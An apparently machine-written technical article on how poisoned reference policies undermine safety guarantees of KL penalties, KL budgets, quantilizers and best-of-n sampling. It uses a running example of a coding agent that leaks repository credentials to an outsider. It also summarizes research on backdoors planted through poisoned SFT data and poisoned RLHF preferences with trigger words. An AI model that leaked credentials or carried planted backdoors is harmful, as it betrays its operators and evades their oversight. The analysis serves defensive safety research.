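# Poisoned reference policies in regularized optimization

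## What a reference policy is and how optimizers are tied to one

In regularized optimization, an AI system is trained or steered toward a high score but penalized for departing from a reference policy, a model that its developers already have and presume safe. Developers of chatbots, reasoning models and coding agents use this method because a system optimized for a score alone can produce outputs that score well but are useless. An adversary poisons the reference policy by shaping that model in advance, so that it already gives harmful outputs enough probability for the system to produce them while staying close to the reference policy.

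The running example is a company's coding agent, a language model that can read a code repository, run commands and edit files. Its task is to make a failing test pass. It could find and fix the bug, or it could send the repository's credentials (passwords and access keys) to an outsider's server and get a working patch in return. A real agent has many other options, but these two are enough for the arithmetic.

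### Policies, rewards and distance

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action or output in each situation. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

The score is a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that only approximates what the designers want. The company wants sound, secure code, but it can measure only the share of tests that pass. Suppose the agent's own fixes earn 0.6 on average and the outsider's patch earns 1. The loss of the credentials does not affect the score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the proxy is a reward model, a second network that learns to rate answers from people's choices between pairs of them. The usual reason for adding a reference policy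 in RLHF, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The reference is often a pretrained model that has been further trained to imitate example outputs, a process called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

Closeness needs a measure, and the standard one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

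KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ), summed over all outputs y.

KL divergence is measured here in nats. If the reference gives the honest fix a probability of 0.999 and the leak 0.001, and training has moved the agent to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.999) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.001), or −0.094 + 0.461 = 0.367 nats. Swapping the two policies gives 0.100 nats, so the order matters. Most penalties use reverse KL, which puts the trained policy first and averages over that policy's outputs. Forward KL puts the reference first and averages over the reference's outputs.

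According to *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reverse KL tends to favor the regions where the reference has high probability, while forward KL does more to preserve everything the reference can produce. In its training experiments, *ARMOR* (2026) found that a model could collapse onto a few shortcuts and incur only a small reverse-KL penalty, provided that the shortcuts already existed in the reference distribution.

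### The penalized objective and its solution

The most common way to tie a policy to its reference is to choose the π that maximizes

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where E[r(y)] is the average proxy reward of the policy's outputs. The penalty coefficient β is the price, in reward, of one nat of divergence. At β = 0.1 the move to a 10% leak rate costs 0.037 and raises the average reward by 0.040, so it just pays.

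In practice, implementations estimate the divergence token by token, from the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for each token. The reward usually arrives once, at the end. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that implementations differ in where they put the penalty. Traditionally, they subtract it from the reward. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each sampled answer against others to the same prompt, usually adds it to the training loss.

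The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes two lines. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β·ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·ln Z, and putting that back into the objective turns it into β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is best when π equals π*.

The optimal policy's probability for each output is the reference's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. An output with zero probability under the reference stays at zero however high its reward. For any two outputs, the ratio of their probabilities is the reference's ratio times exp(reward difference/β). The leak earns 0.4 more reward than the honest fix, which gives the following leak rates in the optimal policy.

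| Leak probability in the reference | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.15% | 5.2% | 95.7% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 86% | over 99.9% |

A value of β means something only relative to the scale of the reward, so coefficients from different recipes are not directly comparable.

Even when the reward is correct, the optimal policy can favor the worse output if the reference favors it strongly enough. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the solution in log-odds. The optimal policy's log-odds for the better output over the worse one equal the reference's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β. Suppose the company repairs its score so that the honest fix now beats the leak by 0.4. At β = 0.1, if the reference leaks more than 98.2% of the time, the optimal policy still leaks more than half the time. Yang and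 colleagues do not count this as a failure of RLHF, because its objective is to balance reward against closeness to the reference, whatever the quality of that reference.

### Other forms of the same tie

Some methods replace the KL penalty with a KL budget, a fixed upper limit on divergence. The best policy within the budget has the same exponential form, with β set to the value at which the divergence reaches the limit. The reference can be the same SFT model, which the developer makes, often from another company's pretrained model. But not every KL limit refers to a fixed model. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a family of methods, including TRPO and PPO, that constrain the divergence between successive policies. These methods measure divergence from the policy before the latest update, so many small updates can add up to a large change.

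A quantilizer is tied to a reference policy without a KL term. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers for a 2016 workshop. According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, a quantilizer ranks the actions in some distribution by expected utility, keeps the top fraction, and picks one at random. The distribution, usually called the base distribution, is the reference policy. The designer supplies it, and the announcement's example is a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. If the leak has base probability 0.001 and ranks at the top, a quantilizer that samples from the top tenth leaks 1% of the time, ten times the base rate. Taylor proved that expected cost can grow by no more than that factor.

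Best-of-n sampling is cruder and needs no training. A program draws n outputs from a model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. The reference is the model that produces the draws, so whoever supplied the deployed model also supplied the reference. The program can select only an output that appears among the draws, so best-of-n raises an output's probability by at most a factor of n. Even so, with a hundred draws and a leak probability of 0.001 per draw, at least one leak appears 9.5% of the time, and the program selects it if the score counts only passing tests.

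Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model, using pairs of answers in which people preferred one. It uses the closed-form solution to define an answer's reward as β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for that answer and the reference's. Training then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, compared with the same ratio under the reference. The reference is typically a frozen copy of the SFT model. Yang and colleagues point out a weakness in this relative measure. If the reference makes a leak fifty times as probable as the honest fix, and training reduces that to ten times, the DPO loss has fallen but the policy still mostly leaks.

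Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher. In the on-policy version, the student writes its own outputs, and training minimizes the reverse KL from student to teacher on them. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is a special case of the penalized objective, with β = 1 and the reward ln(π_teacher(y)/π_ref(y)). Here π_ref can be any model because it cancels out, so for practical purposes the teacher is the reference policy. A student that perfectly matches a leaking teacher leaks at the teacher's rate. π_ref no longer cancels out if a developer gives the reward more weight than the penalty, as the paper's extended method does. The optimum then lies beyond the teacher, in the direction away from π_ref.

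The teacher that a student is trained to resemble may come from the student's own developer or from an outside party. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, trained more than ten specialist models itself and distilled them into one. The experiments in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) use either teachers trained from the student's own base model or the strongest external teacher available for the domain.

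### The starting checkpoint and the reference

In most reinforcement learning on language models, developers take a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model), train one copy of it, and freeze another as the reference for computing the penalty. For example, *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system for AI-assisted peer review, starts GRPO training from the "Expert" model of an earlier stage and uses a frozen copy of that model as the reference, with a KL coefficient of 0.1. Yang and colleagues, in their work on distillation, describe this arrangement as typical of reinforcement learning generally.

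The starting checkpoint determines what the policy produces at first, which matters because reinforcement learning can reward only outputs that the policy samples. A leak with a probability of 0.001 per answer appears in about one in sixty groups of sixteen answers. The reference affects the penalty on every output throughout training, and the closed-form solution depends on the reference but not on the starting checkpoint. An optimizer that reached the exact optimum would therefore end at the same policy from any starting checkpoint that allowed it to get there. Real training runs stop earlier, so both the starting checkpoint and the reference affect the final model.

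Deleting the penalty therefore removes the reference but leaves the starting checkpoint in place, along with anything an adversary planted in its weights. If the starting model is clean and the reference is poisoned, the policy begins without the planted behavior but incurs little penalty for acquiring it. When an experiment uses one poisoned model in both roles, researchers cannot determine which role caused the trained policy to have the behavior.

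### What current recipes do with the KL term

Published recipes from 2025 and 2026 disagree about whether to keep the penalty. The main argument for keeping it is that training on a new objective can erode abilities the base model already had. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* describes KL regularization as a widely used remedy for this forgetting. Another argument is that the penalty stabilizes training. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the GRPO baseline used a KL coefficient of 0.04, and without the KL term its error rose during training when the reward came only at the end of a task. That penalty, however, discouraged divergence from the policy that had generated the latest batch of data. The models were trained from scratch, so there was no older model to stay close to.

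*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the KL term and varies its strength by domain; for mathematics, DeepSeek found that a weak penalty or none can work better. Other papers drop the term entirely. *TACLer* (2026) removes it to let the model realize its "full potential", and *Aryabhata 2* (2026) removes it because the policy and the reference model did not fit together on two graphics processors. *DeepTool* (2026) includes the term in its training formula but sets the coefficient to 0.0, so a published equation does not prove that a reference model was used. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated to include methods from 2026) lists DAPO, Dr. GRPO and Lite PPO among the methods without the term, though it also says that most papers include the penalty. These methods still clip their updates, which restrains each step but does not limit the policy's total distance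 from a fixed model.

A compromise is to keep the penalty but update the reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long training runs the KL term can dominate the loss, until the policy hardly changes. To prevent this, it periodically replaces the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy. *ARMOR* likewise uses the current best model as the reference when it continues training.

Resets loosen the tie to the original model more than they may appear to. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares them with a schedule that keeps the first reference and divides β by the round number. If every round converges, the two methods have the same optimum, although resets did better in the paper's runs. For the coding agent at β = 0.1, a leak probability of 0.1% rises to 5.2% after the first round, 75% after the second and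 over 99% after the third, because each round's leaks become part of the next round's reference.

A full KL penalty also ties the policy to the reference's mistakes. The recent paper *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proves that this prevents the optimal policy from being fully correct whenever the reference is imperfect, and it proposes a narrower penalty. The new penalty applies only to changes in the relative probabilities of answers that a verifier has marked correct, so training is free to remove wrong answers. But the protection is only as good as the verifier. If the company's verifier only runs the tests, it would mark the outsider's patch correct, and the method would preserve the leak's share among the passing answers.

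### Terms for the attack

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a model through its training data or weights. A backdoor is a behavior planted this way, and a trigger is the input pattern that brings it out. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behavior appears. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) describe a case close to the coding agent. They added poisoned examples, less than 1% of the total, to the SFT data of two models. In each example, the model forwards the user's question to an attacker's server and uses the reply. One version of the data was designed to teach the models to do this on every prompt, and another only on prompts that contained a trigger. For the version without a trigger, the attack success rate is the share of all prompts on which the model calls the server,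 and it was between 0 and 0.2% before reinforcement learning began.

The harmful set contains the outputs that must not occur in a given situation. The reference probability of harm, written ε, is the probability that the reference policy gives to that set, which is 0.001 in the running example. An attack success rate measured on a reference model estimates ε, averaged over the triggered inputs. How ε affects later training depends on whether a penalty ties the policy to that model, and this is not always public. Lai and colleagues list a KL coefficient of 0.04 for the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, but none for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, whose training procedure they call opaque.

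## The safety guarantee and the assumption behind it

The argument for tying an optimizer to a reference policy has two premises: the reference rarely does harm, so ε is small in the situation at hand, and the optimizer stays close to the reference. The conclusion is that the optimizer rarely does harm either.

The guarantee is appealing because nobody has to list the harmful outputs in advance. The company with the coding agent needs no rule against sending credentials to outsiders, and no score that accounts for the harm, as long as its reference model almost never does this. But the guarantee depends heavily on the first premise, because the optimizer has no other information about which outputs are harmful. If an adversary raises ε, a developer who monitors only the divergence will see nothing unusual.

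How well the conclusion follows also depends on what "close" means. Quantilizers, best-of-n sampling, KL budgets and KL penalties each define it differently, and their bounds vary with ε in very different ways.

### Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a short proof of Taylor's bound. Rank the actions by proxy reward and go down the list until their reference probabilities add up to q. The quantilizer divides the probability of each action above the cut-off by q and never takes an action below it. The action at the cut-off gets whatever probability remains. That remainder cannot exceed the action's own reference probability divided by q, because the reference probabilities down to and including that action add up to at least q. So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, and summing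 over the harmful set gives

P(harm) ≤ ε/q.

The same reasoning limits expected cost to 1/q times the reference's, provided that no action has a negative hidden cost.

The bound becomes an equality when the harmful actions all rank at the top and ε is no larger than q. At q = 0.1, a top-ranked leak with a reference probability of 0.05 occurs half the time. With a reference probability of 0.1 it occurs every time, because the top tenth then contains nothing else. An adversary who places a probability of q at the top of the ranking therefore determines every action the quantilizer takes. This is easy to arrange in the running example, since the outsider's patch passes every test. A smaller q makes the agent more effective but also easier to control, since at q = 0.001 the adversary needs a reference probability of only 0.001.

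If each draw in best-of-n sampling has probability ε of being harmful, the probability that at least one of the n draws is harmful is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most nε. With ε = 0.001, this probability passes one half at 693 draws. With ε = 10⁻¹², it is at most one in a million even after a million draws. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* treats best-of-n sampling as the natural way to build a quantilizer from a language model, though its author doubts that the gain in performance justifies the computation.

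### What the optimality theorem assumes

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are the best possible rule under certain assumptions. Suppose the designers know only that hidden costs are never negative and that the reference's average cost is at most k. For any strategy, the hidden cost might fall entirely on the action whose probability the strategy raises by the largest factor, t, relative to the reference. The reference's average cost would still be k, but the strategy's would be t·k. If the strategy ever takes an action that the reference never takes, its average cost has no limit, because a cost on that action adds nothing to the reference's average.

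The guarantee therefore depends only on the largest ratio t. For a given t, a quantilizer with q = 1/t collects the most proxy reward, because it gives the top-ranked actions t times their reference probability until the total reaches one. Carey's forum post *When to use quantilization* points out that the worst-case cost can be enormous for a rule that adds an imitation bonus to the proxy reward and then picks the single best action, since the rule puts all its probability on one action that the reference may hardly ever take.

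Vanessa Kosoy restated the problem as a zero-sum game. One player chooses a policy. The other chooses a cost function, and may pick any whose average under the reference is at most 1. The first player receives the proxy reward minus η times the cost, where η sets how much cost matters. In the worst case the cost falls on the action with the largest ratio, so the best policy maximizes

E[r(y)] − η · max π(y)/π_ref(y).

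Quantilization can be seen this way as regularized optimization with a different measure of distance. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while Kosoy's penalty depends on the largest ratio.

The theorem does not cover poisoning, even though its game already contains an adversary. That adversary chooses costs for a given reference and must keep the reference's average cost within the limit k. A poisoner changes the reference so that its average cost exceeds k. Suppose a leak costs the company 1,000 units and the reference leaks once in a million tasks. Then k is 0.001, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 costs at most 0.01 per task on average. If a poisoner raises the reference's leak probability to 0.001, the theorem still holds with the true k of 1, which gives a bound of 10, but the company is still using k = 0.001.

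The theorem also assumes that costs are never negative. Carey proves that if actions can be arbitrarily better than they look as well as arbitrarily worse, only pure imitation of the reference keeps a guarantee. A disastrous action and a very beneficial one can cancel out in the reference's average, and a quantilizer might keep the first and discard the second. The bound ε/q still holds because a probability of harm is never negative.

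### Experiments with sound references

The *Quantilization* entry on the forum LessWrong describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and the experiments are small. Carey compared quantilizers, imitators and reinforcement learning agents on three games whose proxy rewards were deliberately wrong. In one, a simulated one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward when the real aim was to hop. In all three games, the reinforcement learning agents exploited the proxy and the quantilizers beat them. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizers did worse in two games and clearly better only in the hopping task, at q = 0.01. These results support the second step of the argument, but they don't test a corrupted reference, because the demonstrations came from people who were playing honestly.

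*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents that choose among states, a few of which display a falsely high reward. Its quantilizer picks uniformly among the states whose displayed reward exceeds a threshold. If a share s of all states is corrupt, and enough states have truly high reward, the agent's average shortfall from the best achievable reward is at most 1 − (1 − √s)². This bound is about 0.06 for s = 0.1% and 0.53 for s = 10%. The uniform distribution over states corresponds to the reference, and s corresponds to ε.

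The paper also reports a test of the agents on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, and each goal tile was worth 0.9. With two goal tiles, a standard reinforcement learning agent averaged a true reward of 0.03 because it settled on the false tile, while the best quantilizer averaged 0.62. Results varied widely between runs, as expected of an agent that chooses a tile at random and stays there. An adversary who could add false tiles would lower the quantilizer's average without changing the algorithm.

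### KL budgets

A KL budget limits an average, which lets rare outputs grow much more than a quantilizer would allow. To find the worst case, let p be the trained policy's total probability of harm, and sort all outputs into harmful and harmless. The KL divergence then splits exactly into two parts: the divergence between the two groups' totals, and the average divergence within the groups. The within-group part is never negative, so a policy with a budget of B nats must satisfy

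p · ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) ≤ B.

The largest p that satisfies this is the cap on harm. A policy can reach the cap by multiplying every harmful output's probability by one factor and every harmless output's by another, so no tighter bound is possible without further assumptions.

| Reference probability of harm (ε) | B = 0.1 | B = 1 | B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 0.5% | 4.3% | 39% |
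| 10⁻⁶ | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| 0.001 | 3.7% | 22% | no cap |
| 0.1 | 26% | 69% | no cap |

For the entries without a cap, the KL budget is large enough for the policy to produce only harmful outputs. Switching entirely to harmful outputs requires a KL divergence of ln(1/ε) nats, which is 6.9 for ε = 0.001 and 2.3 for ε = 0.1.

The cap falls very slowly as the reference improves, as a slightly looser version of the inequality, p ≤ (B + ln 2)/ln(1/ε), shows. Reducing ε a billionfold, from 0.001 to 10⁻¹², lowers a quantilizer's risk a billionfold, but it lowers the cap at one nat only about fivefold. So the KL budget gives a rather weak guarantee even when the reference is excellent. However, the cap describes the worst policy within the budget, and optimization favors that policy only if harmful behavior increases the reward.

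*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example of what the budget does protect against. It reports a search for token sequences that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha would rate highly. The best sequence found was so improbable under the reference, Llama 7B-chat, that producing it 1% of the time would use 13.35 nats. Doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Now suppose an adversary had planted an output with a reference probability of 0.001. Producing that output 1% of the time would use 0.014 nats, almost a thousand times less. High-scoring nonsense normally uses so many nats because its probability under the reference is so low, and planting an output raises that probability.

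### KL penalties

Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. If R is the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward, it follows that

P(harm) ≤ ε · exp(R/β).

Before rescaling, the harmful outputs have a total weight of at most ε · exp(r_max/β), and all outputs together have a total weight of at least exp(r_min/β). So the penalty, like the quantilizer, multiplies ε by at most a fixed factor, but for the penalty this factor is exp(R/β), where R = r_max − r_min, which is exponential in 1/β. With R = 1, it is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 72 billion at β = 0.04.

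If every harmful output earns Δr more than every harmless one, and rewards do not vary within either group, there is an exact answer. The odds of harm under the optimal policy are

(ε/(1 − ε)) · exp(Δr/β),

and harm becomes likelier than not once ε exceeds 1/(1 + exp(Δr/β)). For small β this is almost the same as exp(−Δr/β), which has a simple interpretation. Switching wholly to harm costs β · ln(1/ε) in penalty and gains Δr in reward, and the two are equal when ε = exp(−Δr/β). For Δr = 1 the exact threshold is 0.27 at β = 1, 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ at β = 0.1 and 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ at β = 0.04.

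An adversary can also reach the threshold by adding routes to a harmful result. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, one action leads to a state whose true reward is almost 1, and every other action leads to a state that displays a reward of 1 but has a true reward of 0. The agent uses softmax, which picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled value, so it is a KL-penalized optimizer with a uniform reference policy. With many actions, it spends nearly all its time in the worthless state, even though that state looks only slightly better. A quantilizer that samples from the two states instead of the actions ends up in the worthless one half the time.

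In practice, a penalty can turn into a budget. Kwa and colleagues note that developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target. If honest improvements leave the divergence below the target, the adjustment lowers β, and outputs that were not worth the penalty at the old β become worthwhile. The factor exp(R/β) is then no longer fixed, and the weaker guarantee for budgets applies.

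For each rule, the table below gives the reference probability an adversary must give harmful outputs to make harm more likely than not, assuming that those outputs rank highest. For the budget, it also assumes that the policy uses all of it to increase the probability of harm.

| Rule | Setting | Value of ε at which harm passes one half |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | q = 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Quantilizer | q = 0.01 | 0.005 |
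| Best-of-n | n = 100 | 0.007 |
| KL budget | B = 1 | 0.035 |
| KL budget | B = 10 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| KL penalty, Δr = 0.4 | β = 0.1 | 0.018 |
| KL penalty, Δr = 0.4 | β = 0.04 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

A probability of one half also matters in practice, because some developers deploy a model so that it favors its most probable output instead of sampling. If a single harmful output has more than half the probability, an agent that always returns its most probable output will do harm every time.

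### Idealizations in these calculations

The argument depends most on the assumption of two reward levels. The leak rates calculated earlier for the coding agent treat every honest fix as earning exactly 0.6, so a leak probability of 0.001 grows to 95.7% at β = 0.04. Suppose instead that 60% of the honest fixes pass every test and the other 40% fail them all. The average reward is still 0.6, but the optimal policy now shifts probability to the honest fixes that pass, and the leak probability is only 0.17%. The adversary therefore needs a harmful output that earns more reward than the best honest outputs the reference can already produce with reasonable probability. This is easier on hard tasks, where the reference seldom succeeds honestly.

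The penalty formulas also assume full convergence, but the cap for a KL budget holds for any policy whose divergence is at most B, however the developer arrived at it. A developer could therefore measure the divergence after training and calculate the cap, but would need to know ε to do so.

B and β refer here to the divergence over whole outputs. Token-level divergences add up, so an apparently strict limit of 0.01 nats per token allows 10 nats over a thousand-token output. Averaging over prompts can also hide a large divergence. If a trigger appears in one prompt in a hundred, a policy that switches wholly to a planted behavior with ε = 0.001 diverges by 6.9 nats on those prompts but adds only 0.069 to the average.

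### Ways the guarantee can fail with a sound reference

Some failures of this argument come from repeated decisions rather than from the reference. MIRI reports Taylor's result that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. This happens because the factor 1/q applies to each decision, and the factors multiply. Suppose the coding agent makes ten edits in a row, and at each one the reference has a 10% chance of removing a security check that slows down the tests. If the choices are independent, the reference removes all ten checks once in ten billion runs. But if removing the check ranks first each time, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that decides edit by edit removes all ten in every run.

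Applying the quantilizer to whole runs restores the original bound, at one in a billion, but requires a way to rank complete plans and sample enough of them. Kosoy extended the theory in this direction for small, fully specified environments. There, an algorithm can efficiently compute the optimal policy, which limits how much more often the agent visits any state than the reference does. Nothing comparable exists for a language model that edits a repository. KL divergence is easier to track over many steps because it is additive, but one nat per decision still adds up to ten nats over ten decisions.

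The other problem is the reward. Kwa and colleagues model the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. They prove that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. If the heavy tail comes from the error and true utility is light-tailed, that policy may be no more useful than the reference. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

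The proof works by slightly raising the probability of extreme rewards. Suppose the reference policy's chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. Raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% increases the average reward by at least about 10, with a KL divergence from the reference of 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 also increases the average by at least about 10, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. At still higher thresholds, the same gain is possible with a divergence that approaches zero.

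In that example the policy behaves like the reference 99,999 times in 100,000, so the failure is mainly a failure to improve. It becomes a safety failure if harm can also be extreme. The theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, including hidden cost, so if cost is heavy-tailed under the reference, a policy can stay within a tiny KL limit and still have an enormous expected cost, even though the reference's own average is modest. The KL limit restricts how often harm occurs but not its size. Controlling the largest ratio, as a quantilizer does, has the advantage of limiting expected cost directly.

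It is less clear how much this matters for current systems. Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of sequences and found that the rewards from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. They prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise true utility without limit when errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility is light-tailed with no upper bound. But they doubt that real errors are independent, and they conclude that the KL term alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does. A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart. The coding agent's score is bounded, since no patch can pass more than all of the tests, but the calculations above show that a poisoned reference can still make the agent leak.

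### Where a trusted reference would come from

A designer can invert the bounds to find how good the reference must be. Suppose the company wants the probability of harm to stay below one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 requires ε below 10⁻⁷. A KL penalty with β = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1 requires ε below about 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹. A KL budget of one nat requires ε of roughly exp(−1,000,000), which has more than 400,000 zeros after the decimal point. No one could confirm an ε that small by sampling, and confirming even the quantilizer's 10⁻⁷ would take tens of millions of samples for each situation tested.

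The theorems assume a reference distribution is given and don't show how to find one. MIRI acknowledges that quantilization depends strongly on how the designers specify the reference distribution, and that it also does badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* says the designers should be able to sample from the distribution many times without ever getting a bad output, but nobody knows how to write down such a distribution.

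The post's alternative is to train a generative model on human behavior and prompt it to act as a good person would. The post acknowledges that the model might imitate someone who merely thinks of themselves as good. Prompting it to imitate an unusually capable person makes its outputs more useful but also makes a bad output more likely. Even an honest imitator assigns some probability to behavior that no one demonstrated.

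A commenter on the post argued that the statistical trade-off between filtering and safety matters less than vulnerabilities from an unsafe training distribution. The calculations here support that for quantilizers and best-of-n, where a sound reference gives a strong guarantee but a modest amount of planted probability destroys it. The evidence is more mixed for KL budgets, since at ten nats the cap is already 39% when ε is one in a trillion. Either way, the first premise is a claim about how someone made a model. If the company downloads its reference from another developer, it is trusting that developer's data, contractors and storage as well as the developer's intentions.

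## What counts as a poisoned reference policy

Trust in another developer's model can turn out to be misplaced for many reasons, and only some of them involve poisoning. A reference policy counts as poisoned if an adversary has deliberately raised the probability of harmful outputs in some class of situations. To put this exactly, write H(x) for the harmful set in situation x and ε(x) for its reference probability. Let ε₀(x) be the same probability for the model that the developer would have had without the adversary. The reference is poisoned, with respect to H and a class of situations C, if the adversary set out to make

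ε(x) > ε₀(x) for x in C

and succeeded.

The harmful set depends on the situation. Sending credentials to an outsider's server is a leak, but a similar command that sends them to the company's own key store may be part of the coding agent's job. The class C may contain every task the agent will get, or only the few that include a trigger. There is no minimum size for the rise, because how large a rise matters depends on the optimizer, as the thresholds in the previous section show.

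The comparison with ε₀ is awkward in practice. Researchers can train a clean copy of a model and measure the difference, but a company that downloaded one set of weights has no clean copy to compare them with.

### Raising the odds of harm

The crudest attack raises ε on every task. If the reference leaks with probability 1 in 1,000 on each task, testing it on 3,000 ordinary tasks has a 95% chance of revealing at least one leak.

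A trigger hides the rise in leak probability from this kind of sampling. Suppose the trigger appears in one task in 10,000, and the reference leaks in half of those tasks. The average leak probability is 0.00005, one-twentieth of that in the crude attack. But if the leak ranks first, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will leak every time the trigger appears. The guarantee holds or fails separately in each situation, so a low average across tasks doesn't prevent leaks when the trigger is present.

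In practice, triggers also don't always confine the poisoned behavior to prompts that contain them. Lai and colleagues tried nine candidate phrases on Qwen3-8B. With the most selective ones, the model called the attacker's server on 94–95% of prompts that contained the phrase and on 0–18% of prompts that did not. With some other phrases, it called the server on 28–29% of prompts without the phrase, close to the 32% for the version with no trigger.

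An adversary can also leave ε unchanged and make the safe alternatives rarer. In the earlier case, honest fixes either pass every test, and so earn as much as the leak, or fail them all. The adversary can make the model worse at fixing bugs, so that it produces failed fixes in place of working ones. The last two columns of the table give the leak rates for a KL penalty with β = 0.1 and for best-of-n with 100 draws, if the program breaks ties at random.

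| Reference | Working fix | Failed fix | Leak (ε) | Leak rate, KL penalty | Leak rate, best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.6 | 0.399 | 0.001 | 0.17% | 0.17% |
| Altered | 0.006 | 0.993 | 0.001 | 14% | 7% |

The bounds from the previous section still hold here, because they already assume the worst about how the harmful outputs rank. But the adversary has removed the competition that kept the actual leak rate far below the bound. A definition based only on ε would miss this attack, so for optimizers that weigh outputs against one another, the definition should also cover deliberately lowering the probability of safe outputs that score as well as the harmful ones.

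### Poisoned rewards and preferences

Under a KL penalty, the odds of a harmful output depend on both the reference policy and the reward, so an adversary can attack either. Multiplying the reference odds of that output by 100 changes the optimal policy as much as adding β · ln 100 to its reward. That addition is 0.46 at β = 0.1, but at β = 1 it is 4.6, more than the range of a reward that runs from 0 to 1. A strong penalty therefore protects fairly well against a poisoned reward but does little against a poisoned reference.

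*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes the best-known attack on the reward side. The attacker is one of the people a developer pays to compare answers for RLHF. The attacker writes prompts that ask for something harmful, adds a secret trigger word, and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. The attacker wants the model to behave safely until someone adds the trigger, and then to comply with any harmful request.

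To simulate this, Rando and Tramèr took an open dataset of human preferences from Anthropic, added the trigger to some of the prompts and swapped their labels. They then trained reward models on this data, starting from Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. This first stage was easy to corrupt. Without poisoning, the smaller reward model scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs. When the trigger was present, poisoning 0.5% of the data lowered that to 42.5%, and poisoning 5% lowered it to 28%. Accuracy did not fall on prompts without the trigger, so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the poisoning.

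The second stage was much harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr used the poisoned reward models to train chat models with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and a KL penalty toward the SFT model. At both model sizes, the backdoor appeared in the chat models only when the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the data. Poisoning 3% was enough if PPO ran for two passes over the data instead of one, or if all the poisoned prompts concerned a single topic, but the single-topic backdoor carried over poorly to other topics. Rando and Tramèr think 5% may be impractical for a real attacker. They note that the attacker cannot choose or label the answers that the model writes during PPO, and they suspect that RLHF tolerates bad labels because honest annotators often disagree anyway. The attack also works only if the developer reuses the same prompts in both stages and does not check the labels.

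When the backdoor did survive, it worked on prompts and topics that the poisoned data had not covered. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data did not have this effect.

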